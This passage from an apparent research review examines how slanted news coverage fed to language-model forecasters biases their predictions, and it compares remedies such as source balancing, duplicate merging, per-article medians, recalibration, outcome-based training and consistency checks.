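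The model may also remove slant before its answer reaches the reader. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries by AI tools in web browsers were consistently less politically biased than the articles, although the average summary was only 82.8% accurate. In the Ukraine study, English material raised the models' forecasts by 1.4 points. A person who gave the model's forecast a weight of 55% would raise their own by about 0.8 points as a result.

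No published experiment appears to have measured how a slanted article affects a model's answer and, through that answer, a person's forecast. Lu and Zhang changed the articles but had no human participants. Schoenegger and colleagues studied human forecasters without using articles. In the closest experiment, He and colleagues changed the chatbot's persona along with its sources, and they measured trust in headlines rather than forecasts.

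Multiplying results from separate studies is a poor substitute for a direct test, because people may give less weight to an answer that looks extreme, or more to one with many citations. In a direct test, researchers would give a model neutral and slanted versions of the same facts, then randomly assign forecasters to see one of the resulting answers. Two more groups would read the articles themselves, which would show whether people absorb more of the slant from the news or from the model's answer.

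## Balancing and screening what the model reads

A developer who wants to keep slant out of a forecast can change what the model reads by adding coverage from another side, dropping some publishers, merging copies of the same report, or describing each source. Researchers have mostly tested whether these steps make the articles more varied, and few have checked whether they make the answers more accurate.

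### What balance could mean

Suppose a besieged town has a true 10% chance of falling this month. Coverage that favors the attackers implies 40%, and coverage that favors the defenders implies 5%. A system that takes equal numbers of articles from each side and averages the probabilities they imply would forecast 22.5%. That is 12.5 percentage points too high, while a forecast from the defenders' side alone would be only 5 points too low. The even mix, which critics of journalism call false balance, does worse because the coverage favoring the attackers was much further from the truth.

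Balance could instead mean weighting each side by its share of expert opinion. If nine in ten military analysts agree with the defenders' side, the mixture becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5%. Most people would want this kind of balance on scientific questions. *When Sources Multiply but Positions Don't*, a post on the blog unbubblehub, gives the example of whether human activity is warming the Earth, where treating denial as the other side would misinform people. But forecasting questions rarely come with a poll of experts, and experts who follow the same slanted coverage may share its slant.

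A developer could also weight each side by its track record. A common rule is to weight each source by one divided by its average squared error. If the defenders' coverage had missed by 5 points on similar past questions and the other side's by 30, the defenders' coverage would get 36 times the weight, and the forecast would be about 6%. Finding the records is difficult because someone would have to work out what each side's past coverage implied and compare it with what happened.

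Finally, balance could mean covering separate information environments and languages. This can add facts that one environment lacks, such as frontline reports that never appear in English, but it doesn't settle how much weight each environment should get. In the study by Khandoga and colleagues, the Ukrainian sources barely reduced the lean.

### When an even mix helps

Averaging cancels slant when the two slants are opposite, equal in size and equal in weight. If the attackers' side had implied 15% and the defenders' side 5%, an even mix would have given the correct 10%. In the notation of the source model used for the Ukraine study, the slants cancel only if w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ = 0. Equal numbers of articles don't guarantee equal weights, so Zhao and colleagues' optimizer, FARO, accounts for each document's position.

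Nobody knows the size of each slant in advance, which is a good reason to mix coverage from both sides. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. In the 10% example, the squared error is 0.090 with the attackers' coverage and 0.003 with the defenders', for an average of 0.046, while the even mix has a squared error of 0.016. A developer who would otherwise pick a side at random therefore does better on average with the mix. One with good evidence that the defenders' coverage is closer to the truth should lean toward it.

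### Questions that no outcome will settle

The case for balancing sources is much stronger for policy judgments than for forecasts. If someone asks a chatbot whether their country should put tariffs on electric cars, no later event will prove the answer right or wrong, so nobody can justify using only one side's articles by pointing to a better Brier score. An answer based on those articles leaves out considerations that the person might have found decisive.

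Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, contrast the US corporate tax rate with what small business owners think of tax policy. Reading more documents should narrow the answer about the rate to one figure, but it should show how widely the owners' opinions differ. They therefore argue that retrieved documents should have the same spread of opinion as the whole collection, which is proportional balance. If 80% of the owners dislike the policy, about 80% of the retrieved documents should express that dislike.

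They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of movement that would turn one distribution into another. For example, on a sentiment scale from −30 to +30, half the collection might score −20 and half +20, while three-quarters of the retrieved posts score −20 and the rest score +20. To match the collection, a quarter of the retrieved posts would have to move 40 points, so the distance is 0.25 × 40 = 10.

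The Amazon team built a system called O-RAG, in which a language model labels every document before any search. The labels record the subject, the sentiment and its strength, and details about the writer. O-RAG reduced the distance by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by as much as 48% on hotel reviews. Five people compared answers about the forum without knowing which system had produced them, and they preferred O-RAG's 79.2% of the time. But matching the spread of sentiment made the results less representative of sellers' business sizes. The share of size categories that appeared fell from 78.3% to 68.1%.

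Agrawal and colleagues measured balance and people's preferences, not accuracy. They also treat the collection as a fair sample of opinion, which would be risky with news. If one party's supporters publish ten times as many articles as the other's, a search that matches the archive's mix of views will reproduce that imbalance.

### Searching for several viewpoints

Ordinary search engines often miss some of the range of opinion on a subject. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) tested them on debate and survey questions, most of which had only two perspectives. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the results covered every perspective in only 40% of cases. They also cite a benchmark in which retrievers favored documents that supported the query's stance, by about 58.5% to 41.5%. A search for whether a town will fall could therefore favor articles that suggest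 it will.

A standard way to get more varied results is to penalize documents that resemble those already chosen. This can remove articles that disagree with the chosen ones, because opposing claims often share most of their words, as in "the town will fall within days" and "the town will not fall within days."

*Uncovering the Bigger Picture* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents NEWSCOPE, a system that retrieves the 100 paragraphs closest to a news headline and groups their sentences by meaning. It then repeatedly picks the paragraph that adds the most new groups, while giving some weight to relevance. Ten copies of a wire report could fill all ten places in an ordinary search, but once NEWSCOPE has picked one copy, the others add no new groups.

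On 103 local news events, the top ten paragraphs from an ordinary search covered 52.8% of the sentence groups. The standard penalty raised coverage to 55.8%, and NEWSCOPE raised it to 74.5%. The share of relevant paragraphs fell from 95.0% with the ordinary search to 90.3% with NEWSCOPE. Results for 147 global events were similar, with coverage rising from 40.0% to 60.8%.

Part of this gain follows from the design, because the score counts the same groups that NEWSCOPE is designed to cover. The groups do not have to be viewpoints. A paragraph about the town's medieval walls adds a new group, and so does a rumor that only one outlet has printed. Tang and colleagues measured relevance and variety, but did not test whether these paragraphs improved a model's answers. In forecasting, a method that rewards novelty could make rumors more prominent.

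Other researchers have tried to vary the search queries. One prompt in *DIVERGE* (2026) gives the model an answer and asks for a question that the answer could address. That question then serves as a search query for the answer's viewpoint. A forecasting system could do the same with one answer in which the town falls and another in which it holds, which would reduce slant in the queries.

Some evidence links the variety of sources to their quality. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* concludes that drawing on more websites improves credibility and reduces political bias. But the audit compared existing search engines and rated their sources, so it does not show that variety caused the difference or that the answers were more accurate.

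### Merging copies of one report

Grouping copies should stop a model from treating one report as several. *Whose Facts Win?* set out to study repetition, but its experiment is also a useful test of this. The researchers gave 13 models a claim from an invented government agency and a conflicting claim from invented social media users. Compared with a single user's claim, two users' identical claims in separate entries shifted the models' preference toward the users by an average of 34 percentage points. Naming both users in one entry changed the preference by only 6 points. Printing one user's claim twice shifted it by 30 points, even though this added no new source.

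Most of the effect evidently came from the repeated text rather than the number of sources. A system that merges copies into one entry, with a list of the outlets that carried it, should therefore avoid most of the problem. In the earlier example, merging the three copies of the slanted report would lower the trusting reader's forecast from 87% to 43%. That is still above the 27% the evidence justified, because merging removes the double counting but not the slant.

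If two reports really are independent, merging them would probably lose most of the value of the second, because the second name on a merged entry hardly affected the models. The researchers also warn that copies are harder to identify in real archives than in their test, and that it would be wrong to remove copies without considering their sources.

One experiment instead trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a claim appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when government and social media sources conflicted. The experiment could not measure accuracy because the facts were invented and neither claim was correct.

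### One forecast per document

Lu and Zhang tested a way to limit the influence of any one article. The model makes a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and the system takes the median. With six articles, the seven forecasts might be 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%, which have a median of 15% and a mean of 29%. But if four of the six articles share a slant and the forecasts are 10%, 15%, 20%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, the median is 60%.

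This test did measure accuracy, and on ordinary news the method improved standard Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to removing the upward push from reading many articles at once. The same model scored 0.159 with no news, so the method recovered only about 30% of the accuracy lost through retrieval.

The method also protected the forecasts as long as invented articles were a minority. One invented article shifted them by 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the method. Five still shifted them by 0.13, compared with 0.215 without it, because most of the roughly seven forecasts per question then rested on invented articles. The same limit applies to ordinary slant. If most of the English-language press expects an advance, the median article will also predict one.

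Taking the median also discards evidence that builds up across articles. Three independent reports from neutral outlets, each three times as likely to appear if the town will fall as if it won't, should together raise a 20% forecast to 87%, but a forecast from each report alone would be 43%, and so would the median. The method misses facts that matter only in combination, such as one article reporting the loss of a bridge and another explaining that all the town's supplies cross it.

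### Approved publishers and source descriptions

Lu and Zhang also tried accepting articles only from a list of the archive's most common publishers. This hardly changed accuracy on ordinary news, and it kept out invented articles from unlisted publishers. However, a publisher's name in an archive doesn't prove who wrote or published the article, so the protection depends on how well each article's origin is checked. A list also doesn't correct slant in the publishers it admits, and it may exclude useful sources. For example, a list of large English-language outlets would have left out every Ukrainian brigade commander on Telegram.

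Another option is to keep the articles and tell the model about their sources. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 611 factual claims for which Google's top ten results contradicted each other. The researchers added Media Bias/Fact Check's information on each outlet's reliability and bias at different stages of fact-checking. The table shows results for two of their three models. Most of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The F1 score, out of 100, corrects for this by averaging performance on true and false claims.

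| Method | Llama 3.1: correct | Llama 3.1: F1 | Mistral: correct | Mistral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources | 71.4% | 66.1 | 77.6% | 70.8 |
| Remove unreliable sources | 71.5% | 66.3 | 77.7% | 71.0 |
| Rank reliable sources higher | 67.8% | 62.8 | 75.1% | 67.8 |
| Describe each source to the model | 73.2% | 68.0 | 79.9% | 73.1 |
| Majority vote of separate passages | 79.9% | 46.0 | 79.5% | 45.8 |
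| Always answer "no" | 79.5% | 44.3 | 79.5% | 44.3 |

Describing the sources helped a little, giving Llama 11 more correct answers out of 611 and Mistral 14 more. Removing unreliable sources made almost no difference, probably in part because Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. Ranking by reliability made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that the most credible outlet may not have the most relevant evidence, and that a model may need to see a misleading claim next to the evidence against it.

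The majority vote, which resembles forecasting from each document separately, looks accurate only because it nearly always answers "no". On claims where most of the passages were misleading, voting reproduced the error. Giving the models ten passages instead of five did not improve accuracy. Balancing a one-sided set by adding articles may therefore have a drawback, at least for small models like these.

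The wording of the developer's instruction probably matters. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favor any outlet had little effect, but that models did respond to instructions about what to consider. When choosing among Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. Telling a model to look for a particular kind of evidence may work better than telling it to be unbiased.

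For forecasting, the most useful description of an outlet would state what it tends to report. A model that correctly used the description "reports an advance at 60% of the towns that hold" would lower its forecast about a besieged town from 43% to 27%, an adjustment it couldn't work out from "leans right". Current models may be able to use such a description, since GPT-6 Sol followed the stated records of sources almost perfectly in the scenarios by Zhang, Jiang and Lu. Ge and colleagues tested older models on factual claims, using descriptions that were mainly about reliability.

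### News services that promise diversity

Many developers buy news that a service has already selected. AskNews, which is popular among builders of forecasting bots, advertises diversity as a feature. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2024), it processes 500,000 articles a day and samples each group of related stories from different countries, languages and political orientations. A page from the software company LangChain describes it as covering 50,000 sources in 13 languages. Neither page reports a test of whether the articles AskNews returns are less slanted.

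Metaculus has measured how accurately bots forecast when they use different search services. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that in early 2025, a bot that used AskNews scored higher than bots that used Exa or Perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and different search setups. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that their scores were so close that noise could explain any differences.

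Using several services may help more than choosing the right one. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the number of services a bot used correlated with its score at 0.42 in fall 2025. Metaculus found that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the rest. However, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports that in spring 2026 the correlation was only 0.19 across 42 bots, and that using AskNews was almost uncorrelated with score (0.06). With so few bots, a measured correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the spring result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

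The correlation may also have little to do with the news, because developers who pay for several services probably put more effort into the rest of the system. Hours of development correlated with the score more strongly (0.32) than the number of sources did. The bot that won in spring combined AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5's search, but Metaculus explicitly declines to credit the win to that combination. Two services can also return the same wire story, so the number of services is a poor measure of how many viewpoints a bot received. None of these comparisons measured the articles' slant or which way the forecasts leaned.

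## Correcting forecasts against resolved questions

A developer can also leave the news as it is and correct the forecasts. If a system's past forecasts about besieged towns were too high on average, the developer can lower its new ones by a similar amount, without knowing which articles caused the error. This usually takes more resolved questions than exist for any one subject.

### A correction with two numbers

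Recalibration means fitting a formula that would have improved a system's past forecasts, then applying it to new ones. The usual formula works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

The number a moves every forecast in the same direction, so it removes a constant lean. If b is above 1, it moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who hedges. If b is below 1, it moves them toward 50%, which helps one who is overconfident.

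Suppose b = 1, and events that a system puts at 30% happen only 20% of the time. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85 and those of 20% are −1.39, so a is about −0.54. A later forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, which the correction lowers to −0.13, or about 47%.

If the developer fitted this correction to one war, it could make forecasts worse in another. In a war where the news favors the defenders, towns rated at 30% might fall 40% of the time. The correction would lower those forecasts to 20%, doubling the error from 10 points to 20. Fitting one correction to both wars would not help either. With equal numbers of questions from each, the 30% forecasts would come true 30% of the time, so the system would look perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts were too high for the first war and too low for the second.

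The formula also cannot separate slant from other causes of a lean. With ordinary news, Lu and Zhang's standard Qwen system forecast 49% on average, but only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". Subtracting 34 points from every forecast would cut its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.134 or slightly less. But neutral placebo articles also raised this system's forecasts, so some of those 34 points probably have causes other than slant. The cause matters when the news changes, because a correction for slant would make these forecasts too low if the coverage became less slanted.

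The AIA Forecaster uses this formula with a = 0 and b = √3, or about 1.73, a value that Alur and colleagues took from earlier theoretical work. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to other questions from the same benchmark gave 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, about half the improvement, even though hedging, which the formula corrects, is a fairly general habit of language models.

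With a = 0, this correction does not remove a lean, and it can enlarge the effect of slant. In the earlier example of the besieged town, the evidence justified 27% and the trusting reader forecast 43%. The correction turns these into 15% and 38%, so the gap grows from 16 points to 23. Alur and colleagues warn that such corrections help only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%. If slant raises a forecast from 45% to 60%, the correction raises it further, to 67%.

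Asking the model to correct itself seems to work less well. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that telling models to start from 50%, the true base rate, modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing between cases.

### How many questions it takes

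A lean of two points is hard to see in outcomes, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. The number of independent questions needed to detect a lean of size d is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of questions that resolve "yes". The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a lean that exists. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.02, n is 7.84 × 0.16/0.0004, or about 3,100. A five-point lean takes about 500 questions and a one-point lean about 12,500.

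Detecting a lean takes fewer resolved questions when the forecaster is accurate, because its errors vary less. The Brier score can roughly replace p(1 − p) in the formula, so detecting a two-point lean in a system that scores 0.10 takes about 2,000 questions. It takes more if the questions are related. For example, if the errors on 100 questions about one war correlate at only 0.05, those questions count as about 17 independent ones by the earlier formula for correlated reports.

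These numbers make it hard to fit a separate correction for each subject. Detecting a two-point lean in each of ten subjects would take about 31,000 questions in total, and the model and the news would probably change before that many had resolved. A reasonable compromise is to estimate a for each subject and then move it toward the overall average, with larger moves for subjects that have fewer questions.

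Outcomes can reveal little about lean on a single subject. Only three of the 65 territorial questions about the war in Ukraine resolved "yes", so the formula implies that their outcomes could reliably show only a lean of about seven points or more. Comparing forecasts made with two sets of sources on the same questions is far more sensitive, because the outcome cancels out. Khandoga and colleagues estimate that about 215 questions would be enough to detect even the half-point shift in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a comparison shows how much the sources changed the forecast, but not which forecast was closer to the truth.

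### Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

Prediction markets produce a new price every day, so researchers can compare forecasts with prices long before a question resolves. In a week of live tests, Alur and colleagues had outcomes for only 64 markets but prices for 1,750 that were still open. Prices are also less noisy than outcomes. The average squared gap between the AIA Forecaster's forecasts and the prices was 0.052, about half the forecaster's Brier score on the markets that had closed. Detecting a two-point lean would therefore take about 1,000 questions with prices, instead of 2,000 with outcomes.

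Traders read the news too, and their reactions move market prices. When Elon Musk announced on June 27, 2025 that his company would release its Grok 4 model just after July 4, the price of a contract on a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. That news was accurate, but traders can react to slanted news as well.

Suppose a town has a 10% chance of falling, but slanted coverage raises both the market price and the model's forecast to 20%. Measured against the price, the model would show no lean. If the model discounted the coverage and forecast 10%, it would appear to lean ten points toward the defenders, and a correction fitted to prices would move its forecast back toward 20%. Researchers can check the prices against outcomes first, as Khandoga and colleagues did for Ukraine, but then they again need thousands of resolved questions.

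Another problem is that a model that can see the market price may copy it. The model will then show almost no lean relative to the price, whatever news it has read. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested moved toward the market price when it could look the price up. The models' Brier scores then ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened the leading commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075.

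### Training on outcomes

Developers can also use outcomes to change the model itself. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date and made eight forecasts. The training program scored each forecast against the outcome, then adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind better-than-average forecasts more likely.

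Sarfati and colleagues note that rewarding a model only for being right or wrong can worsen its calibration, because a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious one. Turtel and colleagues therefore compared five scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's own Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1648. Training with the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome produced the best calibration, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened from 11.0 percentage points to 4.3.

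The researchers also used a statistical model to split each improvement into lower systematic bias, better use of information and lower random noise. Training with the Brier score helped mostly by improving the use of information, while a rule that gives more weight to errors at low probabilities reduced bias the most. This bias includes both any constant lean from the news and the model's own tendencies. Some of the reduction may come from learning that most questions resolve "no". In the training set, 27% of questions resolved "yes", as did 28.5% in the test set, so generally lower forecasts would help on both sets but could do harm on questions with a higher base rate.

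This kind of training could teach a model to discount particular outlets. The published prompts name the outlet with each summary, so a model could learn that questions tend to resolve "no" after reports from a certain outlet. Turtel and colleagues do not test whether this happened. They could swap the outlet names on the summaries, as Dai and colleagues did with citations, and compare how much the forecasts change before and after training.

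*Future-as-Label* (2026) found that training on outcomes improved forecasts more than asking the untrained model several times and taking the median. It is less clear how training compares with the two-number formula. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparing the two with the same data, model and computing budget.

In those experiments, the researchers chose the articles before training began. Afifi and colleagues instead trained a version of Qwen3.5 that could search the web, open pages and look up financial data before each forecast. Its reward was one minus the squared error. After training on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, its calibration error on 265 later questions fell from 18.5 points to 12.8, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

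The trained model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, with refusals counted as forecasts of 50%. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than both. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored about 0.19. Better calibration had evidently not made the model good at finding or using evidence.

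One of the published examples shows how a reward based on outcomes can favor poor research. The trained model was asked on June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It relied on material about the 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and the 2024 election campaign, and at one point treated Trump's election as still uncertain. It forecast 20% and the answer was "no", giving it an excellent Brier score of 0.04, which would have earned a high reward in training. Over enough questions, a model should lose more reward than it gains from bad research, but it can be rewarded for a long time for relying on slanted articles that happen to point the right way. In a period when few towns fall, for example, a model would score well by trusting whichever outlets favor the defenders.

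None of these methods targets slant. The AIA Forecaster's correction addresses hedging, and both training experiments reward accuracy in general. Neither experiment reports the lean of the articles, or whether the trained models reacted less to loaded wording or one-sided selection.

### Track records of sources

Correcting for slant would mean scoring the sources themselves. In the besieged-town example, the useful record is how often the slanted outlet reported an advance at towns that fell (90%) and at towns that held (60%). An accuracy score would be less informative, because every advance the outlet reported may have been real.

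For an outlet that covers many similar events, the record need not be very long. About 20 towns that held would usually be enough to distinguish an outlet that reports an advance at 60% of them from a neutral one that does so at 30%. Distinguishing 60% from 50% would take about 190 towns. Either record must also include the towns where the outlet reported nothing.

Most outlets publish too little on any one subject. In the Ukraine study, the English-language websites averaged about seven articles each. Grouping outlets by owner, country or language would give longer records, but would treat the outlets in each group alike.

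Khandoga and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts that cited different sources, but this measures how well the model used each source, not how accurate the source itself was. Some of the figures also rest on very few forecasts. The figure for open-source intelligence comes from only about 40, so its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way even if those forecasts were all independent.

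Alur and colleagues scored search services by the accuracy of the forecasts made with them. When the model directed its own searches, the Brier score was 0.1140 with one service and 0.1182 with the other. They suspect that the better service returned more relevant text. Since a modest slant adds very little to a Brier score, a developer who chooses a service this way could easily choose the more slanted one.

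### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors can be detected before a question resolves. If a model gives a town a 60% chance of falling and a 60% chance of holding, at least one answer is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such rules, including the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Models that broke the rules less tended to have better Brier scores, but adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not make its forecasts more accurate.

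Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use the direction of such errors to look for a lean. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing store planning to sell online. Each model estimated the chance of success and, in a separate query, the chance of failure. The score is

chance of success + chance of failure − 100.

In one published example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a score of −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. The table gives the averages for all 16 models.

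| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

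Fourteen models had positive scores and two had negative ones. When a scenario included the relevant base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and the average score was zero.

The researchers also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its +10.0 score. The comparison is rough because the score is the sum of two estimates. If both fell by 3.6 points, the score would fall by 7.2. They tested the warning only on GPT-5.4.

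A positive "optimism" score shows that a model tends to overstate whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, gave averages of about 57% for success and 56% for failure. "Optimism" is a doubtful name for this. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%, though only the first seems hopeful. The example in the paper's abstract has a similar problem. It describes a model that rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%, which the formula scores at −15, or pessimistic.

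That tendency still matters in forecasting, because most questions name only one outcome. A system can reduce it by asking the question both ways and averaging the answers. If a model gives a town a 70% chance of falling and a 40% chance of holding, the second answer implies a 60% chance of falling, and the average is 65%.

A slanted forecast can pass this check completely. For example, a town might have an even chance of holding, but one-sided news could lead a model to give it a 70% chance of falling. If the model also gives it a 30% chance of holding, the score is zero. The same weakness appears in another experiment, in which Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable or one unfavorable sentence to each scenario, such as whether a startup's founder had industry experience. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points between the two versions and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8, yet each model's score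 kept its sign, positive for GPT-5.4 and negative for Sonnet. The added sentences contained relevant facts, so part of the difference was justified, but the score doesn't measure how much.

### Text that never resolves

Some forecasts resolve too late to be useful for correction. ForecastBench, for example, includes questions with deadlines as late as the end of 2050. A summary of a week's fighting, or a judgment about whether a government handled a protest well, never resolves, so there is no outcome that could be used to fit a or b, reward the model, or build a track record.

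Corrections learned from forecasts may not carry over to such text. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. Six models scored between −13 and −69. When the models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven scores were positive. A developer who measured only one kind of answer could therefore correct the other kind in the wrong direction.

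A researcher could turn part of a summary into a forecast, for example by having people read it and estimate the chance that the town will fall. Comparing the estimates with outcomes could then show whether such summaries lead readers to expect too many captures, but not whether a summary gave the civilian deaths too little space. Even an ordinary forecast usually comes with an explanation, which recalibration doesn't change. For example, if a developer lowers a forecast from 60% to 47%, the paragraph above it still describes an advancing army.
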